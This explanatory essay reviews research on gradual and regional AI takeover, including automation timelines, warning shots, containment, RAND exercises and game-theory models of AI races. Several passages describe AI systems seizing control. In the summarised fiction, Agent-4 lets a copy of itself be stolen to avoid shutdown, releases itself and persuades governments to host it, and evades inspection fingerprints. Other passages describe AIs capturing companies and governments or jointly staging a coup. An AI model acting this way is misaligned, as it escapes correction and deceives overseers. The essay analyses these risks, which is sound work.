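Governments that stop depending on their people may treat them worse. States that live on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, are a rough precedent. A government that can pay its bills from oil has less need to tax its citizens, and many scholars think this makes it less accountable to them. Norway, the usual counterexample, was a well-established democracy before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it remained one. By analogy, two countries that automated on the same day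 could still treat their citizens very differently ten years later. Automation could reduce a government's dependence on its people further than oil does, by replacing the police and soldiers whom an oil-rich ruler still needs and who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

A state that slows down suffers a different kind of harm. Its people keep more control over their institutions, but they become poorer than their neighbours, and their army becomes weaker than rival armies. Christiano and Critch both expect this. The cautious state therefore looks worse off in the early years.

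*Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) compares Christiano's scenario to the British colonisation of New Zealand, where early adopters gained at first and later lost. Māori tribes sold land to the British in exchange for goods such as guns and metal tools. Each tribe had good reason to trade, because the tools were valuable and because tribes without guns suffered devastating losses in the Musket Wars. But the Māori as a whole did badly. In 1848 the British bought more than 30% of New Zealand for about NZ$225,000 in today's money, and once they had established themselves they broke agreements, confiscated land and waged war. By 1872 the British had a large say over the country's future. The tribes without guns were hit decades before the rest, but the tribes that had armed themselves also lost much of their land and influence.

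The settler analogy fits the pattern of uneven harm followed by a shared loss very well. It is weaker as evidence that AI would produce this pattern, because the settlers had an overseas empire's support from the start, while AI systems would have to get their resources from the societies they were displacing.

A country that automated little on its own initiative could also lose control if its hospitals, banks and ministries ran on AI systems from a country that had already lost control.

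### An illustration with three countries

The timeline below is an invented example, not a forecast, with numbers chosen to make the pattern easy to see. Three countries start with an average income of 100. One automates from year 0, another from year 6, and the third uses little AI throughout. The assumptions are:

- Without automation, people's incomes grow by 2% a year.
- With automation, they grow by 10% a year for ten years. The country then loses control, and its people's incomes fall by 15% a year as AI systems put resources to other uses.
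- From year 20, AI-run economies abroad start to take the energy, land and materials that the third country depends on, and its incomes also fall by 15% a year.

| Year | Early automator | Late automator | Country with little AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 177 | 113 (starts to automate) | 113 |
| 10 | 259 (loses control) | 165 | 122 |
| 16 | 98 | 292 (loses control) | 137 |
| 20 | 51 | 152 | 149 (decline begins) |
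| 30 | 10 | 30 | 29 |

In year 10, people in the early automator are more than twice as rich as people in the country with little AI, and most observers would conclude that caution had been an expensive mistake. By year 16, people in the early automator are the poorest of the three. In year 20, people in the late automator have about three times the income of those in the early automator, although the late automator has also lost control by then. By year 30, people in all three countries are far poorer than at the start.

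Barrett and colleagues' literature survey includes the view that losing control over an AI is a harm in itself, whatever else follows. By that standard, the early automator suffers its greatest loss in year 10, when its people are also richest.

The six-year gap depends on both automators taking ten years to lose control. The late automator may take less time, because latecomers can buy finished products. Many poorer countries, for example, went straight to mobile phones without ever building extensive landline networks. If the late automator used mature AI systems and completed the process in four years, both countries would lose control in year 10 despite starting six years apart.

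### Why would anyone keep going?

If an AI takeover unfolds over ten or twenty years, people could stop deploying the systems that are causing the trouble. A slow scenario, unlike a fast one, therefore needs a reason why they continue.

The usual reason people don't stop is competitive pressure, because any company or country that stops will lose out to those that don't. How much pressure a scenario needs depends on how visible the harm is. In Christiano's scenario, the AI systems are good at making the world look fine, so people have less reason to stop, and moderate pressure might be enough to keep them going. The companies in the Production Web pursue output and don't care about human approval, so the signs of trouble are much more obvious, and people would ignore them only under very strong pressure. Anyone who finds pressure that strong implausible should find the Production Web less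 likely.

Clarke identifies other reasons why people might not change course. Those who profit from the systems would lobby against restrictions. People would be unsure whether anything was wrong, because most of the available statistics would be improving. They would also forget how to manage without AI. If most doctors and lawyers were AI systems, there would be little reason to keep medical and law schools open, and after a generation few people could take the work back. A country that automated late and still had working medical schools and experienced civil servants could therefore reverse course much more easily than one that automated early and had closed its schools fifteen years before.

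Critch argues that one participant may achieve very little by stopping. If one person wanders off from a group walking to a restaurant, the others will carry on, and the wanderer will probably hurry to catch up. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere may be easier than persuading one member to stay behind. Countries under competitive pressure are in a similar position, though the comparison works less well for a country whose absence would halt the others, such as a sole supplier of essential chips.

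Competitive pressure weakens the claim that harm would be very uneven, because strong pressure also gives slow states a reason to hurry. The late automator might start in year 1 or 2 instead of year 6, and the gap would almost disappear. A large gap needs pressure strong enough to stop the early automator from turning back but weak enough for others to wait, which could happen if countries face different amounts of pressure. Two military rivals might automate almost in step, while a country with no serious enemies and a comfortable income from tourism took its time. The widest gaps would then be between the main rivals and everyone else.

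#### Warning shots

A warning shot is a limited AI disaster that shows others the danger before a larger one. If harm arrives country by country, what happens to the first countries could serve as a warning shot for the rest and give them some time to act. In the three-country example, the late automator sees incomes in a neighboring country start to fall after year 10. It then has up to six years to change course. The country with little AI has up to ten years, but the systems that threaten it are abroad, so it would have to persuade or stop other governments.

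Even if the disaster is real, the warning may fail because people don't see it or see it and carry on as before.

Christiano points out that people who are good at catching small failures early may never experience a medium-sized one. Each fix would be sensible, but together the fixes would hide how dangerous the overall situation had become. An AI system trained to produce good performance figures would also tend to conceal its failures, and so would many governments. A state that automated late might therefore learn of its neighbour's trouble several years after it began. Until then, the neighbour's apparent success would make automation look attractive.

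According to Clarke, faster change makes people more likely to take the danger seriously but gives them less time to act. The first warning shot may already be fatal if change is too fast, while people may miss or ignore the warning if it is too slow, as they did for decades with climate change. Clarke is very uncertain which effect matters more but leans towards thinking that faster is worse, because institutions move slowly even when they want to act.

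States also react differently to the same disaster. After the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima, Japan, Germany decided to close all its nuclear power stations, while China paused approvals for new ones and then went on building. Similarly, after a disaster in a country that automated early, some other countries might conclude that AI is too dangerous and others that the first country had been careless.

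A warning shot at least lets somebody learn. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, distinguish catastrophic risks, which allow eventual recovery, from existential ones, after which humanity can't learn from its mistake and try again. They reserve "catastrophic" for widespread harm that affects roughly 10% of the world's population. The United States has about 4%, so a disaster that affected every American but nobody else would not count as catastrophic, and the rest of the world could treat it as a warning.

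### Does everyone end up in the same place?

One objection is that the unevenness is temporary. The three countries in the example take different routes, but all end up poor and with little say over their own future. Every version of the Production Web ends in human extinction. If the final outcome is the same for everyone, the order in which states reach it may not seem to matter.

A reader's comment under Christiano's post describes how one country's choice could harm every country. Some countries might forbid AI-run companies to merge, while others, hoping for a competitive advantage, let a single AI run their whole economy. That AI could eventually gain a decisive advantage over the rest of humanity and turn on it. The cautious countries would then lose control to a foreign AI despite having kept control at home.

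The gap might also be too short to matter. In reply to another comment, Christiano wrote that the period he had described could look brief to an onlooker, and that an overt takeover would follow, perhaps within about a year. He focused on that period because he saw it as the last chance to avoid disaster, not because he expected it to last decades. If the whole process takes two years, a state that automates late has little time to learn anything, and the slow scenario starts to resemble a fast one.

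These are good reasons to doubt that any state would be permanently safe. But the stories assume, rather than prove, that all states end up the same way. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a 2026 critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they combine human disempowerment with uninterrupted technological progress. Wars, chip shortages or a political backlash could interrupt that progress. If it stopped in year 12 of the example, the early automator would already have lost control but the late one would not, and that difference could last indefinitely.

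Carl Shulman, another commenter on Christiano's post, expects that in most such situations people will either use fairly trustworthy AI to fix the problem or lose almost all control. But he can imagine a lasting patchwork, in which AI systems take over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems and robot army stay under human control. This would require a close balance between the centres of power, and the remaining countries would have to solve the alignment problem in time.

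As with a fast takeover, some states could end up worse off than others even if all of them lose control. In Christiano's scenario, Clarke suggests, humans might slowly go extinct, live without real freedom in addictive virtual worlds, keep a small share of influence over the future, or lead fairly good lives with the help of AI systems whose goals people had managed to correct along the way. Clarke applies these outcomes to humanity as a whole, but countries could end up with different ones, particularly if some had bargained for better terms while they still had something to offer.

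Temporary differences can matter a great deal to the people who live through them. Between years 10 and 20 of the example, incomes fall by four-fifths in the early automator and rise by about a fifth in the country with little AI. The objection shows that a state harmed late has not escaped, but the order in which states suffer can still matter, and it may matter most to a government deciding what to do next year.

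### What a short-sighted government would see

In the example, the early automator is better off in every year up to year 14 than it would have been under steady growth of 2%. Elected governments usually face voters again within four or five years, so one that looked ahead only to the next two elections would see only gains. Even over the first 23 years, its people's incomes would add up to more than they would have under steady growth.

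A government might instead count every future year but give less weight to distant ones. The discount rate is the rate at which that weight falls. At 10% a year, an income of 110 next year counts the same as 100 now. The table shows the sum of all future incomes at two discount rates, under the assumptions of the example.

| Policy from year 0 | Total at 10% a year | Total at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
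| Automate at once | 1,340 | 1,980 |
| Never automate, and grow by 2% a year forever | 1,275 | 3,400 |
| Never automate, but decline from year 20 because of AI abroad | 1,068 | 1,734 |

At a discount rate of 10%, the government prefers to automate even though it knows exactly how automating will end. At 5%, it would much rather stay out, provided that staying out keeps the country safe. If the country would decline from year 20 anyway, it does better to automate. So even a fairly patient government might ignore the eventual decline, because it believed the decline would come whatever it did and wanted the good years first.

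The table counts only effects on income. A government that cared about its citizens' freedom, or about their survival after year 30, would consider losing control far worse than the table suggests. Leaders may also have personal reasons to care less about losing control than their citizens do. A 75-year-old ruler might enjoy ten years of growth and an obedient automated police force, and die before the country lost control.

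Governments do sometimes act against distant harms. In 1987 they agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, although much of the harm lay decades ahead. But industry could develop substitutes at a tolerable cost, and nobody had to give up several years of rapid growth. A country that acted during an AI boom would give up much more, to avoid a danger that did not yet appear in its own statistics.

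## Could one country or region be lost while others stay in control?

An AI could take control of one country while people still governed the rest, but outsiders would find it hard to stop the loss from spreading because an AI can copy itself across borders very quickly. But the copies need computers to run on, so a country that had lost control might stay isolated for years if other governments controlled the supply of chips. The outcome depends largely on which country it is and whether its rivals realize in time what has happened.

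### How an AI could take over one state

An AI could gain control of a country without defeating an army. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Daniel Kokotajlo points out that small groups often gain control of much larger ones. He imagines AI systems taking over the company that built or bought them, which then takes over the US government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery". Such a takeover would start in one country because it works through that country's politicians and voters, and people abroad might notice only an unusually successful company.

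Once enough people rely on the AI, their government may be unable to remove it. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* includes a version of the Production Web story in which citizens ask officials to shut down the automated companies. The officials find no way to do so without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

The danger the captured state poses to others depends on its technological lead. Kokotajlo's original argument assumed a "soft takeoff", in which AI resembles the Industrial Revolution but moves 10 to 100 times faster. Since a short lead matters more when progress is fast, he thought a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough to conquer the world. Leads of that length are fairly common, and he saw a reasonable chance that one project could keep its lead for several years.

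Kokotajlo later realized that in this argument he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that its rival lacks. A rival that finds 100 ideas a year needs three years to catch up, but one that finds 1,000 a year needs less than four months. Faster progress therefore shortens the leader's lead in time, unless the leader makes a large share of the discoveries itself.

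The correction makes a lasting regional loss more plausible, because a captured state with a small lead might be unable to conquer its rivals. The loss is less likely to stay regional if the captured state is the world leader in AI. Kokotajlo still thinks a single company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

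### Rival AIs with separate territories

Several AI systems might divide the world between them. In the flash economy, Andrew Critch's scenario of a sudden jump in abilities, the systems share their advances, so none gets far ahead. Groups of them then agree to split the Earth and the space above it into cone-shaped sectors to avoid fighting. Every sector belongs to some AI, so no territory stays under human control.

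AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes something much closer to a regional loss. In this fictional scenario, set in 2027, an American company builds Agent-4, an AI with goals of its own. Agent-4 expects its developer to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. It then allies itself with China's leading AI, which is also misaligned. The United States orders a shutdown, but Agent-4 releases itself on public websites and offers its services to leaders in several dozen countries. It tells them that the Americans want to dominate the world and that it can help them resist.

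More than a dozen governments accept. By December the world has three blocs:

| Bloc | Main AI system | Who holds power |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and its close allies | Elara-3, which shares its developers' goals | People, with advice from Elara-3 |
| China | Deep-2, which is misaligned | The government in name, but Deep-2 controls much of the military technology |
| Agent-4's hosts, including Russia, India, Brazil, Iran and Pakistan | Agent-4 | Governments in name, but many have put Agent-4 in charge of aiming drones and missiles |

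The harm depends partly on what each government has to gain from Agent-4. The United States and China have powerful AI of their own, so they lose less by refusing Agent-4. Countries without powerful AI fear permanent dependence on the United States, which makes them willing to risk accepting Agent-4.

The two misaligned systems estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over, so they settle for a deal in which Deep-2 gets half of outer space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 manages the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. People keep the Earth, although Elara-3 later helps overthrow the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes.

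This ending is a weak guide to what would really happen. The scenario's main author is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the group, and made the deal hold largely because that was easier to model than a world war. Kokotajlo found the events "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", but added that similar things happen quite often in the group's role-playing exercises. The middle of the scenario is more useful. There, one AI gains very different amounts of power in different countries even though anyone can download it.

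### Loss of control in a smaller war

The first country to lose control might not be a leading developer of AI. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) considers how civil wars, proxy wars and wars involving smaller states could contribute to a loss of control. Such wars are common. The paper cites a count of 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946.

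A government that fears defeat may deploy an AI system before it is safe. A long war also wears down the civil service and the officer corps, so the government may let AI take over intelligence, administration and command. For example, a government in the eighth year of a civil war might let an AI decide which towns get supplies and which commanders get paid. If the AI began to pursue its own goals, the government could lose control of its army while every neighbouring government kept control of its own.

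Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their paper. Commanders might become more cautious in wartime, since a weapon that behaves unpredictably can lose them a battle. AI could also strengthen a weak state by improving its records and reducing corruption. The argument depends on smaller states or armed groups getting highly capable AI, perhaps from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The two recent loss-of-control incidents they cite, both from July 2026, came to light through the UK's AI Security Institute and OpenAI, not through a government at war.

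An AI that took over a poor country at war would control few data centres and little industry, so it would be less able to threaten anyone else. But if armies in several countries had downloaded the same flawed model, that model could fail in more than one war.

### Why a local failure might spread

The second part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* is the best-known argument that a local failure would spread. In its scenario, AI systems have their own goals but behave well as long as people can easily replace them. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack disrupts automated systems in one place. Their failure creates conditions that other systems did not encounter in training, so those fail too. People end up depending on powerful, influence-seeking systems that nobody can remove.

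Christiano calls this a "correlated automation failure," which sounds like an accident. Kokotajlo regards the phrase as a euphemism. In a comment under his review, he describes powerful AI systems deciding that it is time to join together and overthrow human rule, as in a coup.

Accidents spread between countries through connections such as a shared power grid or payment system, but a coup could break out in countries with no direct connection if copies of the same AI identified the same opportunity in each. Cutting cables might stop an accident from spreading, but it would do much less against copies already running hospitals and armies on the other side.

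A chain of failures doesn't require misaligned AI. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) warns that millions or billions of AI agents, each doing exactly what it is meant to, could together cause something like a stock market flash crash, but not limited to finance.

Chains of failures sometimes stop at a border. In August 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio cut electricity to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Quebec kept its power, largely because its grid connects to its neighbours' grids through direct-current links, which did not pass on the disturbance. Engineers had built that separation long before the blackout. Few countries have anything similar for their software, since companies worldwide buy from the same few suppliers.

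### What containment would need

To keep a loss of control regional, other governments would need to separate their networks from the affected country's, stop the AI from building up power abroad, and form a coalition willing and able to do both.

#### Separate networks

A country can cut itself off from the internet, as Egypt did for about five days during the protests of early 2011. But a government under an AI's influence is unlikely to isolate itself, so its neighbours would have to cut the links from their side.

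Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines more drastic measures for RAND, an American research organisation. One is to shut down the internet worldwide by interfering with how it routes traffic and looks up addresses, or by physically disconnecting equipment. Vermeer concludes that this would severely disrupt essential services and probably wouldn't fully work, because the internet has so many alternative routes. Another is to set off nuclear weapons in space to produce electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. Covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and other nuclear powers could mistake them for the start of a nuclear war.

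These findings are less discouraging for a regional loss, because Vermeer assumes that the AI has spread around the world or soon will, and deliberately leaves out local measures such as dividing up networks or cutting power to data centres. Neighbouring governments would rely on those measures. They should work reasonably well for a country whose banks and hospitals run on computers within its borders, but badly for one that rents its computing from the country it wants to cut off.

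#### No foothold abroad

Governments probably can't prevent an AI from copying itself abroad. An AI model is a set of files, and nobody can recall files from every computer that has downloaded them. Agent-4 escapes through theft, copies hidden in cryptocurrency-mining farms, and public download sites. It still needs governments to host it, because they have most of the computing power outside the leading AI companies.

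Keeping the copies away from large data centres is more realistic, but still difficult and expensive. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, American inspectors visit other countries' data centres and look for a digital "fingerprint" that shows whether Agent-4 is running there. The AI Futures Project is very unsure whether such a test would work against an AI trying to evade it. The later treaty shuts down about 90% of the world's AI computing power for several months, and its enforcers hope that no more than 5% is hidden.

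#### A willing and able coalition

A government may be unwilling to remove an AI that influences it, because the country may not look lost. In the scenario, the governments hosting Agent-4 see falling crime and stronger armies. They see sanctions from the United States and its allies as an attempt to keep them weak. The United States also offers to share 15% of its AI computing power with countries that accept inspections. Many accept, but Agent-4's hosts refuse because they would still depend on the United States.

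What a coalition can do varies greatly by country. Outsiders might be able to isolate a small state with two large data centres, but they could not safely force their way into those in the United States, China or Russia, because an AI that controlled one of those governments might also influence its nuclear forces. Weak states pose a different problem. Kempkey and colleagues note that in a war zone, nobody may have the undisputed authority, physical access or security to inspect a system and switch it off.

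### How long could the loss stay regional?

No direct evidence shows how long a regional loss would last. In the competing-AIs scenario, less than two months pass between Agent-4's public release and the global treaty, but that pace is an assumption. A loss could remain regional for much longer if neither side could defeat the other, or if both were afraid to try.

The balance could shift quickly if the two sides grew at different rates. Suppose AI systems control a region with 20% of the world's computing power and put everything they produce into adding more, so the region's computing power doubles every year. The rest of the world also has to feed and house people, so its computing power doubles only every two years. The region catches up after four years. If an embargo kept the region from adding chips, the rest of the world's advantage would grow from 4:1 to 16:1 over the same period.

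The numbers are invented, but they show why it matters where the loss occurs. An embargo could work against a country that imports its chips, but it would be nearly useless against an AI that controlled Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Better algorithms could also weaken an embargo by letting the region do more with the chips it already had.

### How officials responded in an exercise

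Governments might spend much of the available time trying to work out who was responsible. That was the main difficulty in Robot Insurgency, an exercise that Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*. RAND ran it four times over two months beginning in spring 2025, with a total of 50 participants. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Each two-hour session simulated a meeting of the president's most senior national security advisers.

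In the first half, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks come in from around the world. Nobody knows who is behind it. The second half takes place a week later, when participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to seize factories, and their motives are unknown.

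Participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed:

- **China.** They would treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait.
- **Terrorists.** They would build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- **A rogue AI.** They would work with China at once to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

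The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time. A wrong guess about who was responsible could therefore start a confrontation between the two countries best placed to contain the AI. Participants found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, including isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

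They also doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, and they would have needed help from the companies, some of them foreign, that made and ran those systems. In the second half, participants in all four sessions considered international cooperation vital and wanted a back channel to China set up before the crisis. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting American weakness.

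The exercise is limited evidence about a regional loss. The attack was worldwide from the start, so participants never had to decide whether to isolate one country. Nobody played China, whose leaders would have faced the same uncertainty about the Americans. The organisers also revealed the culprit after a week, whereas a real investigation could take much longer or reach the wrong answer. Still, Smith and colleagues found the same disagreement over attribution in every session, including the one made up entirely of current or former officials.

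*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes related problems that officials faced in exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each exercise, 15 to 20 senior officials responded to criminals using a fictional AI model for cyberattacks, so people were behind the harm. The officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. In the scenario, their own government had funded the model's developer, so acting against it meant admitting a mistake and damaging a strategic asset. They needed help from other countries, but international negotiations moved too slowly to be useful during the crisis.

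## Would a disaster that hits everyone equally make rivals hold back?

A disaster that would hit every state equally gives a government good reason to hold back if it expects its rival to do the same, but little reason if it expects the rival to go ahead anyway. Researchers have studied this choice with game theory, which works out each side's best move given what it expects the other to do, but their results seem to conflict. In one model the size of the disaster has no effect on the race, while in others a large enough disaster makes mutual restraint stable, meaning that neither rival would gain by abandoning it. Much of this apparent conflict comes from the models' different assumptions about the rival.

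In all of these models, a disaster harms both sides equally. That assumption fits a fast takeover that overpowers every government better than it fits harm that reaches countries one at a time.

### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

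A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Losing to a successful rival is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's abilities and the leader is ahead by 0.2. The follower can win only by choosing a safety level more than 0.2 below the leader's. If e = 1, second place is worth nothing to the follower, so it will take any gamble that might win. The leader then has to cut its own safety level to 0.2, so that even a follower with no precautions can't overtake it. At that level, the chance of disaster is 80%. If e = 0.5, the leader can keep its safety level at 0.4, because the follower would rather accept second place than win with a safety level below 0.2. In general, the leader's safety level equals its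 lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) points out that this model assumes the disaster affects everyone equally. The model has no separate number for the size of the disaster, but size affects e, which measures how bad losing is compared with disaster. Suppose winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 0. If disaster is also worth 0, then e = 1. If disaster is worth −100 to everyone, losing is halfway between the best and worst outcomes, so e = 0.5. If it is worth −900, e falls to 0.1, and a leader ahead by 0.2 can take every precaution. A worse shared disaster therefore makes the teams more careful. The follower has something to gain from holding back, because letting a safer leader win reduces the danger.

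Knowing more about the teams' abilities can make the race more dangerous, because teams that learn they are closely matched take less care over safety. With two teams, e = 1 and abilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if no team knows any team's ability, including its own, and 67% if both teams know both abilities.

Sharing the prize makes the race safer. Bova and colleagues add a pledge that the winner will give part of its profits to good causes. If the teams valued those causes as highly as their own profits, pledging half the prize would halve the effective enmity.

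### How a shared loss can cancel out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two states race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do. Whichever deploys first takes the whole prize. If the AI escapes control, both states suffer the same loss. In the version with no prize for second place, the expected payoffs are:

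First = πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second = −(1 − π)D

The symbols mean:

- π is the probability that the AI does what its developer intends.
- V is the value of the prize.
- D is the loss to each state if the AI escapes control.
- I is the cost of deploying.

The term (1 − π)D appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares coming first with coming second. The advantage of being first is πV − I, which does not depend on D.

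When V = 100, I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 1,000, deploying first gives 80 − 200 − 10 = −130, and coming second gives −200. Deploying first is terrible, but still 70 better than coming second. If D = 100, the payoffs are +50 and −20, and the difference is again 70.

Tan allows safety to improve with research, so π rises the longer the first state waits to deploy. But a state that waits while its rival deploys today gets no benefit from this, because the rival's AI is the one that might escape.

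Tan uses the term "suicide region" for prizes that are large enough to make a state want to be first but too small to justify the expected loss. In the example, being first is better than being second whenever the prize exceeds 12.5. With D = 1,000, deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize exceeds 262.5, so the suicide region runs from 12.5 to 262.5 and includes the actual prize of 100. With D = 100, the region runs only from 12.5 to 37.5. When there is no second prize, the region exists for any positive D, provided that success isn't certain.

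In this version of the model, states deploy in the same circumstances whatever the size of the disaster, because the lower boundary of the suicide region stays at 12.5. Tan concludes that a greater danger widens the region. It widens because more of those deployments are no longer worth the risk, not because states become more eager to deploy.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds something similar for companies. In its model, firms race when the market is above a critical size, even though they expect to lose on average from reaching AGI.

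### What the rival is expected to do

Tan compares coming first with coming second but leaves out a third outcome, in which neither state deploys. Both states then keep what they have, which would score 0 in the model. With D = 1,000, mutual restraint is far better than −130 or −200.

The next table adds this outcome to the example, on the assumption that if both states rush to deploy, each has an even chance of being first and only the first pays the cost of deployment.

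| Loss to each state (D) | Both hold back | Deploy while the rival holds back | Hold back while the rival deploys | Both rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | +50 | −20 | +15 |
| 250 | 0 | +20 | −50 | −15 |
| 1,000 | 0 | −130 | −200 | −165 |

If a state expects its rival to rush, rushing is better by 35 in every row (last two columns), so the size of the disaster, D, makes no difference. If it expects its rival to hold back, the size does matter, because rushing gives 70 − 0.2D and holding back gives 0 (second and third columns). Holding back is then the better choice only if D exceeds 350.

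At D = 250 the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by deploying, regardless of what the other does, but if both deploy, each gets −15 instead of the 0 it would get if both paused. At D = 1,000 neither wants to break a mutual pause, though neither wants to pause alone. At D = 100 both would rather race than pause, although the rest of the world, which shares the disaster but not the prize, might prefer that they pause.

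Tan's paper contains the same contrast in its discussion of nuclear weapons. A state that refrains from a first nuclear strike can expect to survive, so Tan scores waiting as 0, and the harm from war does deter an attack. The formula for the smallest prize that would justify a nuclear strike is the same as the one for deploying AI, but waiting is safe only in the nuclear case. It would be safe in the AI race too if a rival could be relied on to hold back.

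#### The RAND model

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the choice so that both kinds of expectation are possible. Two countries each choose normal or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI receives A and the second receives a smaller amount, B. If only one country accelerates, the other still finishes first with probability x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both suffer the same loss, c.

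Accelerating against a slow rival raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a coordination game, where mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable but both countries do better under mutual restraint.

Suppose A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2. The gain from accelerating is 0.3 × 80 = 24, so a shared loss c of 20 would not stop the race, but a loss of 30 could. But if the other country is already accelerating, both will suffer c whatever this country does, and accelerating still adds 24 to this country's payoff. The cancellation Tan describes therefore also occurs in the RAND model. Abraham and colleagues state that, in all their games, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will want to do the same.

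The two papers differ mainly in their starting point. As Tan explains, the RAND model covers the time before a race begins, when each side can still choose whether to take part, while Tan's covers a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. Which model fits the United States and China depends on what each government believes, which can't be derived from either model.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts with a single-round game between the United States and China that ends in mutual sabotage. Adding existential risks that accumulate over time to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

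#### How much trust is enough?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does. In its illustration, the outcome is worth 10 to each state if both hold back and only 1 if both race. The losses it describes include war between great powers and the end of democracy at home, as well as loss of control of the AI.

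They also show how a state could rationally race despite sharing the risk of extinction. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, leading either to loss of control or to Chinese military dominance. If the United States considers those two outcomes equally bad, it will choose the 10% risk. An agreement would change this choice if it brought the 20% below 10%, even if it didn't rule out a Chinese project completely.

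Katzke and Futerman conclude that even inspections that are far from perfect could support an agreement, because the worse a race would be, the less certain each side needs to be that the other will hold back. In the worked example, with D = 400, a state should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 78% chance that its rival will too. With D = 1,000 the threshold is 21%, and with D = 10,000 it is about 2%. A greater danger can therefore deter a state that has some doubt about whether its rival will deploy, though not one that is sure of it.

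These percentages are probably too optimistic, because the example treats losing to a rival with a well-controlled AI as no worse than the status quo. In Tan's prose, however, the winner effectively ends the loser's sovereignty. If that counted as a loss of 500, the necessary confidence at D = 1,000 would rise from 21% to 64%. Mutual restraint would still be stable once established, but rivals would need much more trust to reach it.

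### Four strategic worlds

The prospect of a large enough disaster might also make a state pause even when it knows its rival won't. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find this in a model where two states choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Pausing means giving priority to safety, and a state that pauses can still win. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced, based on surveys of AI researchers, and zero if the winner paused.

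C measures how bad a catastrophe is when a safe win is worth 1, so C = 5 means that a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good. It also matters how far ahead the leading state is, how much better winning is than losing, and how uncertain the technology is. Different combinations of these quantities produce four "worlds". The ranges below follow from the paper's formulas when the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low. In the last column, one state has a lead of 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that a state gains by racing.

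| World | Stable behaviour | Range of C if the states are level | Range of C if one is ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what they expect | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

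The Trust world is the same situation as the coordination game and the trust dilemma. In the Subversion world, which is new, the leader is likely to win even if it takes its time, so it has little reason to accept the danger. A large lead can therefore make the leader more careful, but the world still isn't safe, because the laggard will probably lose unless it gambles.

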